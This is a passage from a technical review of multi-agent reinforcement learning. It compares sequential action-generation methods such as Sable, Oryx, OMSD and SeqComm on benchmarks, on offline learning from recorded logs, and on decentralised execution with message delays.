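| Covering landmarks | 0.95 | 0.81 (MAPPO) |
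| Connector | 0.95 | 0.93 (IPPO) |
| SMAX | 0.94 | 0.93 (IPPO) |
| Level-Based Foraging | 1.00 | 1.00 (MAPPO) |
| MABrax | 0.56 | 0.82 (MASAC) |

Sable's lead is large in two groups and small or absent in three. In MABrax, the simulated-robot group, Sable is well behind MASAC, a method that can reuse older data, and slightly behind MAPPO.

The scores for individual tasks vary more. In the Connector task with 23 agents, Sable averaged 0.64 over training, compared with 0.24 for IPPO and −0.13 for MAT. On a simulated humanoid, Sable scored 2,066 points and MAT scored 391. But with eight robots in a large warehouse, MAT averaged 10.1 deliveries and Sable 8.0. MAT was also ahead in the varied StarCraft-style battles with 10 and 20 units. Sable's advantage over MAT therefore does not simply increase with team size.

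### Scaling to more than 1,000 agents

Most benchmarks are poor tests of scaling because, as the team grows, either the observations get longer or the simulator becomes too slow. Mahjoub and colleagues adapted Level-Based Foraging by removing everything outside an agent's view from its observation, which kept the observation's length fixed. Even then, the simulator was too slow for more than 128 agents.

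They therefore built Neom, in which the agents together have to form a repeating pattern of numbers, such as 1, 0, 1, 0. Each agent chooses one number, and the whole team receives a reward based on how close its pattern is to the target. The researchers tested teams of 32, 512 and 1,024 agents:

- With 512 agents, Sable processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT.
- With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the 80 gigabytes available on the graphics processor. Sable's memory use grew linearly.
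- IPPO used even less memory, mostly because its networks are much smaller. It started well with many agents but got worse as training continued.
- Sable's reward was consistently higher than MAT's, by a small margin.

If the MAT implementation in these tests reprocessed the whole list for each agent, as in the original pseudocode, some of the speed-up could come from MAT's lack of a cache.

Sable did not fully solve the largest task. With 1,024 agents, its average return was about 25, which according to Mahjoub and colleagues means that roughly 40% to 50% of the agents reached their targets.

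Neom is also a weak test of the value of linked actions. Each agent observes whether it is in the correct position and which actions it has already taken, so it could keep a correct number and otherwise try a new one. No pattern uses more than five different numbers, so every agent could find the right one within five attempts without knowing anything about its teammates. The hard part is probably learning this rule from a single reward that depends on 1,024 agents.

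To save memory at this scale, Sable treats each time step as a separate sequence, as MAT does, and splits the team into chunks of 32 agents. For 1,024 agents, this reduces the table of pairs from 1,048,576 entries to 32,768 (32 chunks of 32² entries each). However, Sable then has no memory of earlier time steps, and agents in early chunks cannot use the observations of agents in later ones. This version therefore differs from the one that did best in the 45 tasks.

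### Memory of the past explains Sable's higher scores

Unlike MAT, Sable uses retention, has a memory of earlier time steps, and has newer versions of two standard network components. Mahjoub and colleagues separated the effects of these changes in two warehouse tasks and two SMAX tasks, tuning every version the same way.

In the warehouse tasks, Sable without its memory only matched the original MAT and did significantly worse than a MAT with the two newer components. This newer MAT and the memoryless Sable have the same components and information, and differ mainly in whether they use attention or retention. Attention seems to have led to slightly better reward when neither method had access to past timesteps.

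Retention makes a long memory practical. Suppose four robots act for 100 time steps. Attention within each time step needs 16 scores, or 1,600 over the whole period, while attention over all 400 items together needs 160,000. Retention can carry all 400 items forward in a fixed-size summary, although older items fade.

The experiments do not include a MAT with its own memory, so they do not show that retention is the only practical way to get the higher scores. Wen and colleagues did give MAT a short memory of the last four observations in one StarCraft battle, with three stalkers against five zealots.

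During training, Sable's memory use still grows with the length of the recorded sequence unless the program splits the sequence into chunks. Mahjoub and colleagues tried chunks as short as one-sixteenth of the full sequence in the warehouse. Memory use fell, and performance stayed about the same. Agents from the same time step must be in the same chunk so that the encoder can combine their observations.

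### Multi-Agent Mamba

Daniel, de Kock and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models*, replaced MAT's attention with Mamba, another network that carries a summary through a sequence. For each item x, Mamba calculates

hᵢ = Āᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + B̄ᵢ xᵢ

yᵢ = Cᵢ hᵢ

This resembles retention, with Ā acting as the decay factor. But retention always uses the same κ, whereas Ā, B̄ and C depend on the current item, so a trained network can retain more of the summary after some items than after others.

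Multi-Agent Mamba makes three replacements:

- The encoder runs Mamba over the agents' observations in both directions and adds the results, because a single run would give each agent information only about those earlier in the list. Both directions share most of their parameters.
- In the decoder, ordinary Mamba replaces masked self-attention. It needs no mask, since the summary contains only earlier actions.
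- A new block, CrossMamba, connects actions with observations. It calculates C from a second sequence, so the observations can determine what the network reads from the summary of the actions. C has a similar role to the query in attention.

Unlike Sable, Multi-Agent Mamba can lose information from one agent to the next within a time step. How much the first agent's action influences the last agent depends on the product of the Ā factors in between. The network can learn to keep these factors close to 1, but in a large team it has to do so across many agents.

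Daniel and colleagues tested the method on 21 warehouse, foraging and SMAX tasks, with ten training runs each. It matched or beat MAT on 18 of them, if a difference within the uncertainty counts as a match. Its average score was higher than MAT's in seven tasks, the same in two and lower in 12, mostly by very little. The three clearer losses were:

| Task | Multi-Agent Mamba | MAT |
|---|---|---|
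| Robotic Warehouse, small layout, 4 robots | 16.98 | 18.60 |
| SMAX, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| Level-Based Foraging, 4 agents, 5 food items, 15×15 grid | 0.943 | 0.979 |

Its largest gains were in the battles 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m, where it scored about 0.12 more than MAT out of a possible 2. Averaged over all tasks, it reached the same final performance as MAT and learned faster.

They also measured the time per evaluation step in the varied StarCraft-style battles as the number of units increased. MAT's time grew roughly with the square of the number of agents, while the times of Multi-Agent Mamba and MAPPO grew linearly. MAPPO doesn't choose the agents' actions in sequence, but it still has more observations and actions to process when the team is larger.

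In these fairly small teams, the quadratic growth in MAT's time may come less from attention scores than from repeated work in the decoder. Without a cache, the decoder sends every earlier action through its learned layers again for each new agent. This takes n(n + 1)/2 passes through the layers for n agents, or 210 passes for 20 agents. A cache would reduce those 210 passes to 20, and MAT's time might then grow almost linearly at this scale.

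### Neither replacement shortens the chain of decisions

Sable and Multi-Agent Mamba reduce the computation in each decoder run, but they still generate actions one agent at a time, so a team of 1,000 agents needs 1,000 consecutive runs. Throughput can be high despite this delay, because a program can run many copies of the environment in parallel. If 32 copies each take 0.2 seconds to produce a joint action, the program produces 160 joint actions per second, but each team still waits 0.2 seconds for its own.

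Generating actions in groups would be faster than generating them one at a time. Suppose a warehouse has ten crossings with three robots at each. One robot at every crossing could decide first, then a second at every crossing, then the third. This takes three generation steps instead of 30. The joint action is no worse for it if robots at different crossings cannot affect one another within the time step.

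The groups have to fit the situation, however. If two robots at the same crossing decide at the same time and each drives forward with probability 1/2, they block each other a quarter of the time, as they could with parallel heads. The controller would also have to form new groups as the robots move. The action dependency graphs of Ding, Tang and Jing are one way to describe such groups, since agents can decide at the same time if no chain of links connects them. The number of steps depends on the longest chain in the graph, which can be much shorter than the list of agents.

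## Does sequential generation help when a team learns from recorded data?

Sequential generation can help a team that learns from recorded data, because such data often mix several ways of coordinating. But the agents may not need it after training. In one group of robot tests, policies that used teammates' actions only during training scored higher than a fully sequential policy.

In offline learning, a team learns from a log of past observations, actions and rewards, and cannot try out actions itself. This is useful when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. Formanek and colleagues mention historical train schedules, traffic records and robot trajectories as possible logs. MAT's original training method, PPO, does not work in this setting because it needs fresh data from the current policy.

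### A log with two conventions

Suppose two robots approach each other in an aisle with a left and a right lane, as seen from above. They collide if they choose the same lane and pass otherwise. The log combines recordings of two teams with different habits, so the robots choose (left, right) in half of it and (right, left) in the other half.

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions. If each robot has its own parallel policy, each learns to choose each lane half of the time, so the robots collide half of the time even though the log contains no collisions. A sequential policy learns that the first robot chooses either lane and the second takes the other, so it reproduces both conventions without collisions.

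The payoffs are the same as in the XOR game, where separate policies learned one of the two solutions by trial and error. Training them by imitation does not push them toward a single solution.

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition*, work out how the problem grows with the number of agents. In their example, the n agents in the log either all choose 0 or all choose 1. If each agent is imitated separately, all 2ⁿ joint actions are equally likely, but only two of them are in the log. The chance of producing one of those two is 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two agents and about 0.2% for ten.

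The problem is smaller if the agents can tell which convention applies, for example because one robot has already begun to move left.

### Training against recorded teammates

A log may also contain failures, so most offline methods learn from rewards as well as by imitation. Using rewards does not always make separate policies work together. *CODA* (2026) points out that when one agent changes its policy during ordinary training, its teammates encounter the change and can adapt. A fixed log contains only the old behaviour, so methods that improve each agent separately against it can cause miscoordination, even with a critic that uses information from the whole team.

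Suppose the log from the aisle looks like this:

| Recorded joint action | Share of the log | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (left, right) | 20% | 1 |
| (right, left) | 20% | 1 |
| (right, right) | 60% | 0 |

Each robot goes right in 80% of the log, so each robot's best response to the other is to go left. If both switch to left, they collide every time, even if the critic predicts the reward of every joint action exactly. A sequential policy avoids this because the second robot learns what to do when the first goes left.

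*CODA* keeps the policies separate and changes the data instead. It trains a diffusion model on the team's recorded behaviour. The model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, then produces artificial recordings that resemble what the current joint policy would do.

### Guessing the value of missing joint actions

The second difficulty is that the critic has to estimate the value of any joint action that is not in the log. If the estimate is too high, training makes that joint action more likely. A team that learns by trial and error would soon try the action and discover the mistake, but an offline team can't try it. The error can also spread, because the critic uses its estimate for one time step to calculate the value of the step before.

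The more agents a team has, the more joint actions are missing from its recorded data. With ten agents that each have five actions, a log of one million time steps could cover only about a tenth of the joint actions, even if the situation never changed and no joint action occurred twice.

A simple critic can make this error in the aisle too. Suppose it adds one value per robot, and the log contains only the two successful conventions. If the critic assigns 0.5 to every individual choice, it fits the log perfectly, since each recorded pair adds up to 1. But it then also predicts 1 for (left, left), which is a collision.

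*Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (Lee, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses an additive critic of this kind with a non-sequential method. Each agent learns a generative model of its own recorded actions. At run time, each agent draws several candidate actions from its model and shifts them towards higher estimated values. The method's guarantee allows for an error that depends on how far the true team value is from a sum, and in the aisle this difference is large.

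Sequential generation alone does not prevent such guesses either. A sequential policy trained with an inaccurate critic can still learn to choose (left, left), so offline methods also need a way to keep the policy close to the recorded data.

### An earlier transformer without linked actions

The Multi-Agent Decision Transformer of Meng, Wen and colleagues (2022) applied Decision Transformer to teams. Its sequence is ordered by time, and each agent chooses an action from its own history without seeing its teammates' current choices. Using a transformer therefore does not by itself link the agents' actions.

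*Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces Decision Transformer to an earlier idea called upside-down reinforcement learning. Decision Transformer uses only ordinary supervised learning, so it avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. But in the aisle example, both conventions earn the same return, so asking for a high return does not determine which one the robots should follow.

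The Multi-Agent Decision Transformer can still do well where this ambiguity matters less. On one set of recordings from the StarCraft battle 5m_vs_6m, Formanek and colleagues report an average return of 16.8 for it and 16.5 for their own sequential method, Oryx, with no significant difference. In the larger battle 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Oryx scores higher, with 17.9 against 12.8.

### How Oryx learns from the log

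Oryx, which Formanek and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, combines Sable's network with implicit constraint Q-learning (ICQ). ICQ looks for the policy with the highest value that stays within a set distance of the recorded behaviour μ. The solution has the form

π(a | τ) ∝ μ(a | τ) × exp( A(τ, a) / α )

Here τ is the history of observations and actions, A is the advantage and α is a temperature. A small α strongly favours the recorded actions with the highest advantage, while a large α keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. An action that never occurs in the log has μ = 0, so its probability stays at zero however high the critic's estimate for it.

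Each round of training goes like this:

1. The program samples recorded sequences, usually 64 sequences of 20 time steps, and draws a random order of the agents.
2. The encoder processes the observations. The decoder receives the recorded actions and outputs both action probabilities and action values for each agent, given the actions of the agents before it.
3. The critic learns from the recorded reward and the value of the recorded next actions, so its target does not depend on actions that the policy might prefer but the log lacks.
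4. For agent j, the program adds up the conditional advantages A₁ + … + Aⱼ of the recorded actions.
5. The policy learns to imitate agent j's recorded action with a weight proportional to exp((A₁ + … + Aⱼ)/α).

Take the log with 60% collisions, and suppose that the current policy matches the log and α = 0.5. If the first robot goes left, the second always goes right, so the expected reward is 1. If the first robot goes right, the expected reward is 0.25. The average over the log is 0.4, so the first robot's advantage is +0.6 for left and −0.15 for right. The weights, apart from a normalising constant, are:

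| Recorded joint action | First robot's weight | Second robot's weight |
|---|---|---|
| (left, right) | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| (right, left) | 0.74 | 3.32 |
| (right, right) | 0.74 | 0.45 |

After a full update with these weights, the first robot goes left 53% of the time. The second robot always goes right when the first goes left, and goes left 71% of the time when the first goes right. The robots now pass each other 86% of the time, up from 40% in the log, and they never choose (left, left), a pair that doesn't appear in the log.

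### A maze in which the agents must differ

Formanek and colleagues tested each part of Oryx in a small T-shaped maze. At the first time step, two agents each choose green or orange without observing anything. They then start at the bottom of the maze and have to reach the goals at the ends of its two arms, one green and one orange. The team earns a reward of 1 if both agents stand on the goals they chose, which is possible only if they chose different colours. Each agent sees its own choice only briefly, so it has to remember it, and the agents have to avoid blocking each other at the junction.

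The researchers recorded one log during Sable's training, with an average return of 0.559, and another from the finished policy, which succeeded every time. They trained each version ten times:

| Version | Log from training | Log from finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full Oryx | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Without teammates' current actions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Without memory | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Without ICQ | 0.00 | 0.00 |

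The second row is the most direct evidence that linking the actions helps. In that version, a constant replaced the earlier agents' actions during both training and testing.

Independent choice alone does not explain a score of zero, because two agents that pick colours at random differ half of the time. Perhaps the agents' inputs were so similar that the shared network always gave them the same colour, or perhaps they failed at the junction. Parallel policies could in principle solve the maze if one agent always chose green and the other orange. The result therefore shows that Oryx needs the earlier actions to learn this task, but not that every parallel method would fail.

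### Larger teams and other recordings

The largest teams had 50 agents and played the routing puzzle Connector. With few agents, Oryx was only slightly better than an older form of ICQ in which agents choose actions in parallel. With about 23 or more agents, Oryx performed almost as well as the system that had produced the recorded data, while the older method reached about 25% of that system's performance. The tests with 40 and 50 agents used only three training runs each.

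In the main text, this comparison method is called MAICQ, which combines the agents' values into a team value. According to the appendix, a fully independent version did better and became the baseline for the larger teams. Both versions also differ from Oryx in their network and type of memory. The log came from Sable, whose actions are already linked in the way Oryx's network represents them, which may have favoured Oryx. Formanek and colleagues could not run the Multi-Agent Decision Transformer on the larger teams because it ran out of memory.

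They also tested Oryx on 65 existing datasets. It matched or beat the best published result on 34 of 43 StarCraft datasets, 14 of 16 for simulated robots and all six for the warehouse. The individual results vary a lot:

| Dataset | Oryx | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, corridor, good data | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| StarCraft, 5m_vs_6m, expert data | 56% | 84% |
| StarCraft, 2s3z, data from part of a training run | 17% | 55% |
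| Warehouse, smallest layout, 4 robots | 16.71 | 14.39 |
| Running robot, 2 agents, random data | 7.8 | 39.7 |

The StarCraft figures are win rates. For these datasets, the researchers adjusted Oryx's policy temperature to the quality of the data and took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. They did not repeat the test without teammates' actions here, so Oryx's wins could also come from Sable's memory or from ICQ.

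A sequential policy trained on recordings from one task also performs poorly on others. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Oryx and two offline versions of Sable on recordings from several tasks with different numbers of agents. Performance on unseen tasks was on average 3.2 times as high as after training on a single task. Adding more recordings of the same tasks helped much less. All three methods generate actions in sequence, so the study does not test whether parallel policies would generalise as well.

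### Using earlier agents' actions only in training

If a team needs just one good convention, it can use sequential information to agree on one during training and then choose in parallel. The sequential score decomposition method of Qiao and colleagues, called OMSD, does this for continuous actions:

1. A central critic learns the value of joint actions from the log.
2. For each agent, a diffusion model learns which actions are typical in the log, given the situation and the earlier agents' actions.
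3. The program updates the agents in order. It moves each agent's action in a direction that combines higher value with greater similarity to the log, given what the earlier agents' latest policies now do.

The second part of this direction is the score, ∇ log μᵢ(aᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), where s is the state. It points from agent i's action toward more typical ones.

In a one-step test, two agents each choose a number and receive the product as their reward. The recorded actions cluster around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). If the first agent has settled on a positive number, the conditional model pulls the second agent towards 0.8. A model of the second agent's actions alone has two equal peaks, so it pulls the agent towards the nearer one, even if that peak has the wrong sign. OMSD earned 1 in every run. Separate models averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, even with a central critic, which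 suggests that about half of the runs ended with opposite signs.

The finished OMSD policies are deterministic and need no information about teammates' current choices. They can still be very good. OMSD and Oryx report average returns on the same recordings of simulated robots:

| Recordings | Oryx | OMSD |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 6 agents, expert | 4,784 | 5,545 |
| Running robot, 6 agents, medium and expert | 4,183 | 5,237 |
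| Running robot, 6 agents, medium | 3,753 | 4,695 |
| Running robot, 6 agents, part of a training run | 3,521 | 4,582 |
| Four-legged robot, 2 agents, expert | 2,061 | 2,191 |
| Four-legged robot, 2 agents, medium and expert | 1,863 | 2,002 |
| Four-legged robot, 2 agents, medium | 1,427 | 1,619 |
| Four-legged robot, 2 agents, part of a training run | 1,213 | 1,009 |

OMSD is ahead in seven of the eight rows. The comparison is imperfect because the methods differ in many ways, and Qiao and colleagues warn that different versions of the physics software change the scores noticeably. They also note that every agent in these recordings observes the full state. The results suggest that such agents can do without linked actions at run time, but they do not show how agents with only local views would perform.

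OMSD's performance depends heavily on the quality of its conditional models. In a task where three agents chase a target, it scored 161.4 on expert data with diffusion models, but at most 68.1 with simpler ones. The policy that came with the pretrained critic scored 100.2, so using a poor model of the earlier agents' influence gave a lower score than using none.

Qiao and colleagues describe OMSD as insensitive to the order of the agents. They tried three of the six possible orders on a hopping robot with three agents and found no significant difference. Their largest team had six agents, so the order might matter more in larger or more varied teams.

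### Generating extra recordings one agent at a time

*MASTARS* (2026) also generates behaviour sequentially, but to create additional training data. It generates eight time steps of behaviour for one agent after another, and each agent's eight steps depend on those already generated for earlier agents. MAT links only the actions within one time step.

The program starts from a recorded stretch and, for each agent, finds the moment when its situation had the highest estimated value. It keeps that agent's recording up to that moment and replaces the rest. The agent with the latest such moment goes first because it has the least to replace. Agents with more to replace follow, since they have more freedom to adapt. A diffusion model fills in each agent's missing part while the completed recordings of earlier agents stay fixed. Other networks then infer the actions and rewards, and the program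 rejects stretches that do not fit a learned model of the environment.

Existing offline methods can train on the enlarged dataset without becoming sequential themselves. Across three such methods and nine datasets of simple movement tasks, the average scores were:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original recordings only | 30.56 |
| Full MASTARS | 41.10 |
| MASTARS without sequential generation | 34.60 |
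| MASTARS with a random order | 32.87 |
| MASTARS with the reverse order | 35.21 |

Sequential generation accounts for 6.5 of the 10.5 points gained, but only with the chosen order. With a random order, the result was slightly worse than without sequential generation. Scores for single tasks often vary by ten points or more between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The tests also used deliberately small datasets, where extra data can help more.

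Generating one candidate stretch took 0.12 seconds for three StarCraft units and 8.3 seconds for 25. The program generates these stretches only while building the dataset, and the trained agents can still choose their actions in parallel.

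## Can such a team run without a central controller?

MAT needs a central controller in its original form, but a team can avoid this in two ways. The agents can message one another their choices in turn before they act. Alternatively, the program can train a sequential policy and derive a separate policy for each agent from it. Two methods that do this lost little or no performance in StarCraft. However, their sequential policies did not pool the agents' observations as MAT does, so MAT could lose more.

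### What MAT needs at every time step

MAT's encoder takes in the current observation of every agent, and its decoder generates actions one at a time, using the earlier actions to generate the next. If one computer runs both parts for a team of robots, each robot sends it an observation and receives a command. The computer takes longer to generate commands for a larger team, but each robot still waits for only one exchange of messages.

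Without that computer, each robot could run its own copy of MAT. All the robots would broadcast their observations, then west would choose an action and send it to the others, then north, and so on. Every choice after the first now has to wait for a message. Suppose a message takes 5 milliseconds and a decoder run takes 0.2. For ten robots, ignoring the encoder, the times in milliseconds are:

| | Central computer | Robots passing on their actions |
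|---|---|---|
| Sending observations | 5 | 5 |
| Ten decoder runs | 2 | 2 |
| Sending commands or actions | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 12 | 52 |

Robots that need a new command every 20 milliseconds could use the central computer but not the chain of messages.

The robots can skip the action messages if all copies of MAT are certain to make the same choices. Ye and colleagues use this idea in their theory, where every agent observes the full state and can work out the whole joint action locally. Each robot would run the full decoder, take the most probable action at each step instead of drawing at random, and carry out only its own part. That would take 7 milliseconds in the example. But every copy must receive exactly the same observations, because if one robot misses a message, its copy may generate a different joint action from the others.

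### Lost messages and failed robots

A single lost message can cause a collision. In the earlier example of a partly trained MAT at the crossing, west waits and north drives. If east receives north's choice, the chance that east also drives and the two robots block each other is 5%. If the message is lost and east's program fills in "wait" for north, that chance rises to 90%. East could instead wait whenever a message is missing, which works at a crossing but not in every task.

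Even rare message losses can affect most time steps in a team of ten robots with no controller. Each observation has to reach nine other robots and each action has to reach every later robot, which makes 90 + 45 = 135 deliveries per time step. If each delivery independently fails 1% of the time, all of them succeed in only 26% of time steps. A central computer needs 20 deliveries, which all succeed 82% of the time. Robots can resend lost messages, but that adds to the delay.

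The effect of a robot's failure depends on its place in the decision order. If the first robot stops sending, all the others have to wait until their programs time out. If the last one stops, the others have already chosen their actions, although they may have relied on its response.

A central controller generates every robot's action, so it does not have to wait for a failed robot to choose one. But it may keep telling the west robot to cross after that robot's motor has broken, while the north and east robots wait. It can avoid this only if the observations reveal the fault and training has included similar faults. The whole team also stops if the controller fails, while agents with separate policies can at least keep acting when the connection breaks.

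### Where central control is practical

Central control suits tasks that leave plenty of time between decisions. Ding, Su and colleagues mention power dispatch, inventory management and shipping, where decisions are minutes, hours and days apart, respectively. Networked traffic signals also allow enough time, since a light usually stays the same for several seconds. A robot with many joints has much less time, but central control can still work because cables connect its motors to a shared processor.

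The Multi-Agent Transformer is a poor fit for drones that fly out of radio range, underwater robots with slow connections, and cars from manufacturers that share no control system.

*JointPPO* (2024), which also generates actions one by one from the joint observation, argues that decentralised execution is not suitable everywhere. Decentralised execution gives up shared observations that could help agents cooperate, so there may be little reason to use it where a reliable connection already exists.

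### How SeqComm replaces the controller

Sharing observations does not by itself link the agents' choices. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on multi-agent pathfinding, points out that communicating agents usually still draw their final actions independently. To link their choices, the agents have to include the choices themselves in their messages.

SeqComm, the method from Ding, Su and colleagues that chooses a new decision order at every time step, sends both kinds of information:

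1. Each agent turns its observation into a shorter list of numbers, called a hidden state, and broadcasts it.
2. Each agent imagines that it decides first. It draws an action for itself, puts the others in a random order and predicts their actions. It can do this because all agents share the same policy network.
3. A world model, which is a network that predicts the next observations and the reward, continues this imagined future for 5 to 20 time steps. The agent calculates the average predicted reward over one or two such futures.
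4. The agents broadcast these averages. The one with the highest average decides first and sends its actual action to the others.
5. The remaining agents repeat the comparison for second place, taking the first agent's choice as fixed, and continue until everyone has a place.
6. All agents carry out their actions at the same time.

The agents send their hidden states once, then send only the averages and the actions in n − 1 further rounds of messages. Ten agents would need nine of these rounds, or 45 milliseconds at 5 milliseconds each. Ding, Su and colleagues therefore consider SeqComm more suitable for tasks that tolerate delays. They also assume that communication is free, and they did not test the effect of lost messages.

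SeqComm removes the central computer but not the need for shared information, since every agent still receives the hidden states of all the others.

### SeqComm's guarantee and results

SeqComm's improvement guarantee for exact updates holds whatever the order, so errors in the world model can only lead to a worse order.

A second theorem limits how far the world model's predicted return can fall below the true one. If ε is the model's error, measured as the largest expected difference in transition probabilities, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is at least

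2γε / (1 − γ)²

With an error of 1% and γ = 0.99, the value used for StarCraft, the theorem's bound is 198. No return can exceed 100 in that case, so the bound gives no useful assurance about the order.

The earlier results compared SeqComm with other decision orders. Comparing it with another method, TarMAC, gives better evidence of whether sending actions helps. TarMAC's agents exchange hidden states and then choose in parallel. Ding, Su and colleagues rebuilt TarMAC on MAPPO, the basis of SeqComm. Both teams share their observations, but only SeqComm's agents share their choices.

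SeqComm did better than TarMAC in all three movement tasks and in the StarCraft battles. Versions of SeqComm with a fixed or random order also beat TarMAC in most tasks, so the learned order cannot be the only reason for its advantage. This comparison is better evidence that linking the agents' choices helps than the usual one between MAT and MAPPO, in which only MAT pools the observations.

However, the tasks favoured communication. In the movement tasks, agents could not observe one another, and the researchers made the agents larger so they would collide more often. The results are learning curves from five runs, with no final scores for TarMAC.

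Agents may not need to communicate with the whole team. In two movement tasks with five agents, SeqComm did best when each agent communicated only with its two nearest neighbours. It did worse with no communication.

### Training with linked choices, then removing the link

Another option is to use the earlier agents' actions only during training. In *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, Wang, Ye and Lu do this with a method called MACPF. Each agent has an independent policy, which scores every action, and a correction, which changes those scores according to what earlier agents chose.

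Suppose the second agent in the XOR game has independent scores of 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, so the softmax gives action 2 a probability of 0.73. If the first agent has already chosen action 2, the correction might add 4 to the second agent's score for action 1. The second agent then picks action 1 with probability 0.95. Without the correction, it would still pick action 2 with probability 0.73.

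The team uses the corrected policy to collect data. Both policies train on the same batches, but each loss updates only its own part of the network. The independent policy learns from estimated rewards instead of just copying the corrected one, which pushes it toward actions that work without the correction. After training, the agents keep only the independent policies.

In a one-step game with two equally good joint actions, the corrected policy learned both, and the independent policy reached the best reward in all five runs, while MAPPO never reached it. In four StarCraft battles, the two versions of MACPF performed about equally well throughout training. Wang and colleagues show this with learning curves but do not report the difference as a number.

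They do give final win rates for the independent policies after two million time steps. FOP is an older method on which MACPF builds, and it treats agents as independent even during training:

| Battle | MACPF | FOP | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.5% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 91.9% | 57.1% | 85.0% |
| MMM2 | 78.8% | 50.6% | 67.9% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 72.6% | 45.0% | 78.0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 5.9% | 2.8% | 13.0% |

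Wang and colleagues count MACPF as equal to or better than the best comparison method in 16 of 18 battles, but they treat results within one standard deviation as equal, and MACPF has the highest average in eight. In a more direct test, they removed only the correction from training, and MACPF did worse in all four battles they tried. Using earlier agents' actions during training can therefore improve the final policies, even though the agents never receive those actions afterward.

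### Copying a finished sequential policy

Ye and colleagues use a simpler way to convert a sequential policy into separate ones. They train the sequential policy with PPO, then use behaviour cloning to teach each agent to imitate its actions from its own history. In StarCraft and football, the separate policies performed about as well as the sequential one. These results are also learning curves, from three runs.

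Copying is risky if the sequential policy still varies between several solutions. As with the log that mixed two conventions, separate copies lose track of which actions go together. At the crossing, suppose a sequential policy always sends exactly one robot through:

| How often west, north and east drive | Sequential policy | Copies that draw at random | Copies that take their most probable action |
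|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

In the first row, every robot waits more often than it drives. If each takes its most probable action, they all wait forever. In the second row, the sequential policy chooses the same solution almost every time, so copying does little harm.

Lee and colleagues observed this problem in the XOR game. Their central policy, which was not sequential, had learned the two valid pairs, but the separate copies again mixed actions from different pairs. With continuous actions, a copy can also choose an action between two good ones. For example, if half of the examples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the obstacle.

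More training does not remove the mismatch between a linked policy and separate copies. According to *Decentralized Master-Mind*, this mismatch is at least as large as the total correlation, which measures how strongly the agents' actions depend on one another in a given situation. The total correlation is one bit for an even mixture of the two XOR solutions and zero when the policy always chooses the same joint action. The mismatch measures how far the copies depart from the original policy, not how much reward they earn, so a team can still do well by keeping only one solution.

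Gupta and colleagues object that methods of this kind usually need an explicit order of agents, which complicates decentralised execution. In MACPF and Ye and colleagues' method, the order matters only during training, because the trained agents do not wait for one another.

Other methods improve how sequential policies are trained. *Backpropagation Through Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) passes gradients from later agents back to earlier ones, so that an agent learns how its action affects its teammates' responses. This helped the agents find the best joint action in two small games where MAPPO and HAPPO converged on a worse one. But the trained agents still choose in a fixed order and need the earlier actions at every time step.

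### What separate policies cannot recover

The successful conversions do not show how much MAT would lose if it were split into separate policies. In both StarCraft experiments, each agent's sequential policy used its own history and the earlier agents' actions. MAT's decoder also uses information from every agent's current observation, and separate policies would have to do without that too.

Wang and colleagues' proof that separate policies can match the return of linked ones assumes that every agent observes the full state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that an optimal set of separate, deterministic policies still exists when agents have only local views. But that set is optimal only among policies that use those local views, and a controller with all the observations may do better.

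In the earlier example, only agent 1 can see the lamp. Unless agent 2 gets a message or some other clue to the lamp's colour, no method of training or copying can raise the average of separate policies above 0.5.

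## Can agents that choose at the same moment coordinate as well?

Agents that choose at the same moment can coordinate well if they all act on the same plan. In Consensus MAT (CMAT), from Zhao and colleagues, a network makes a plan from the joint observation, and all agents then choose at once. CMAT did better than MAT and four other methods in most of the nine scenarios its developers tested. But it always makes the same plan in the same situation, so if its agents switch at random between two conventions, they will sometimes fail.

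### How Consensus MAT forms a plan

Like MAT, CMAT is a central controller with an encoder and a decoder. MAT's decoder generates actions, while CMAT's decoder refines a list of numbers that represents the plan. Each time step goes like this:

1. As in MAT, the encoder processes all the observations with unmasked attention and no position codes.
2. A compression network turns the encodings ô₁, …, ôₙ into a single vector e₀. It calculates several weighted averages of the encodings, using weights that depend on their content, and passes the averages through a small network.
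3. The critic estimates the team's value from e₀. MAT instead averages one estimate per agent.
4. The decoder uses e₀ to produce a refined vector e₁, then produces e₂, and so on up to eₘ. It has position codes, which tell the network how far the refinement has progressed. By default, m equals the number of agents.
5. Another compression network combines e₀ to eₘ into one consensus vector c.
6. For each agent i, a small network takes in c and ôᵢ and outputs action probabilities. The program draws all the actions at once.

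At the crossing, c might encode the plan "north goes first". Suppose that under this plan the north robot drives with probability 0.98, and the west and east robots each wait with probability 0.97. The north robot then gets through alone with probability 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.92, even though the robots sample their actions independently given c.

The joint policy is

π(a | o) = π_c(c | o) × π₁(a₁ | o, c) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, c)

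CMAT computes c deterministically, so π_c(c | o) is always 1. The probability of a joint action is then a product of separate probabilities, as with any parallel heads.

### One probability ratio for the whole team

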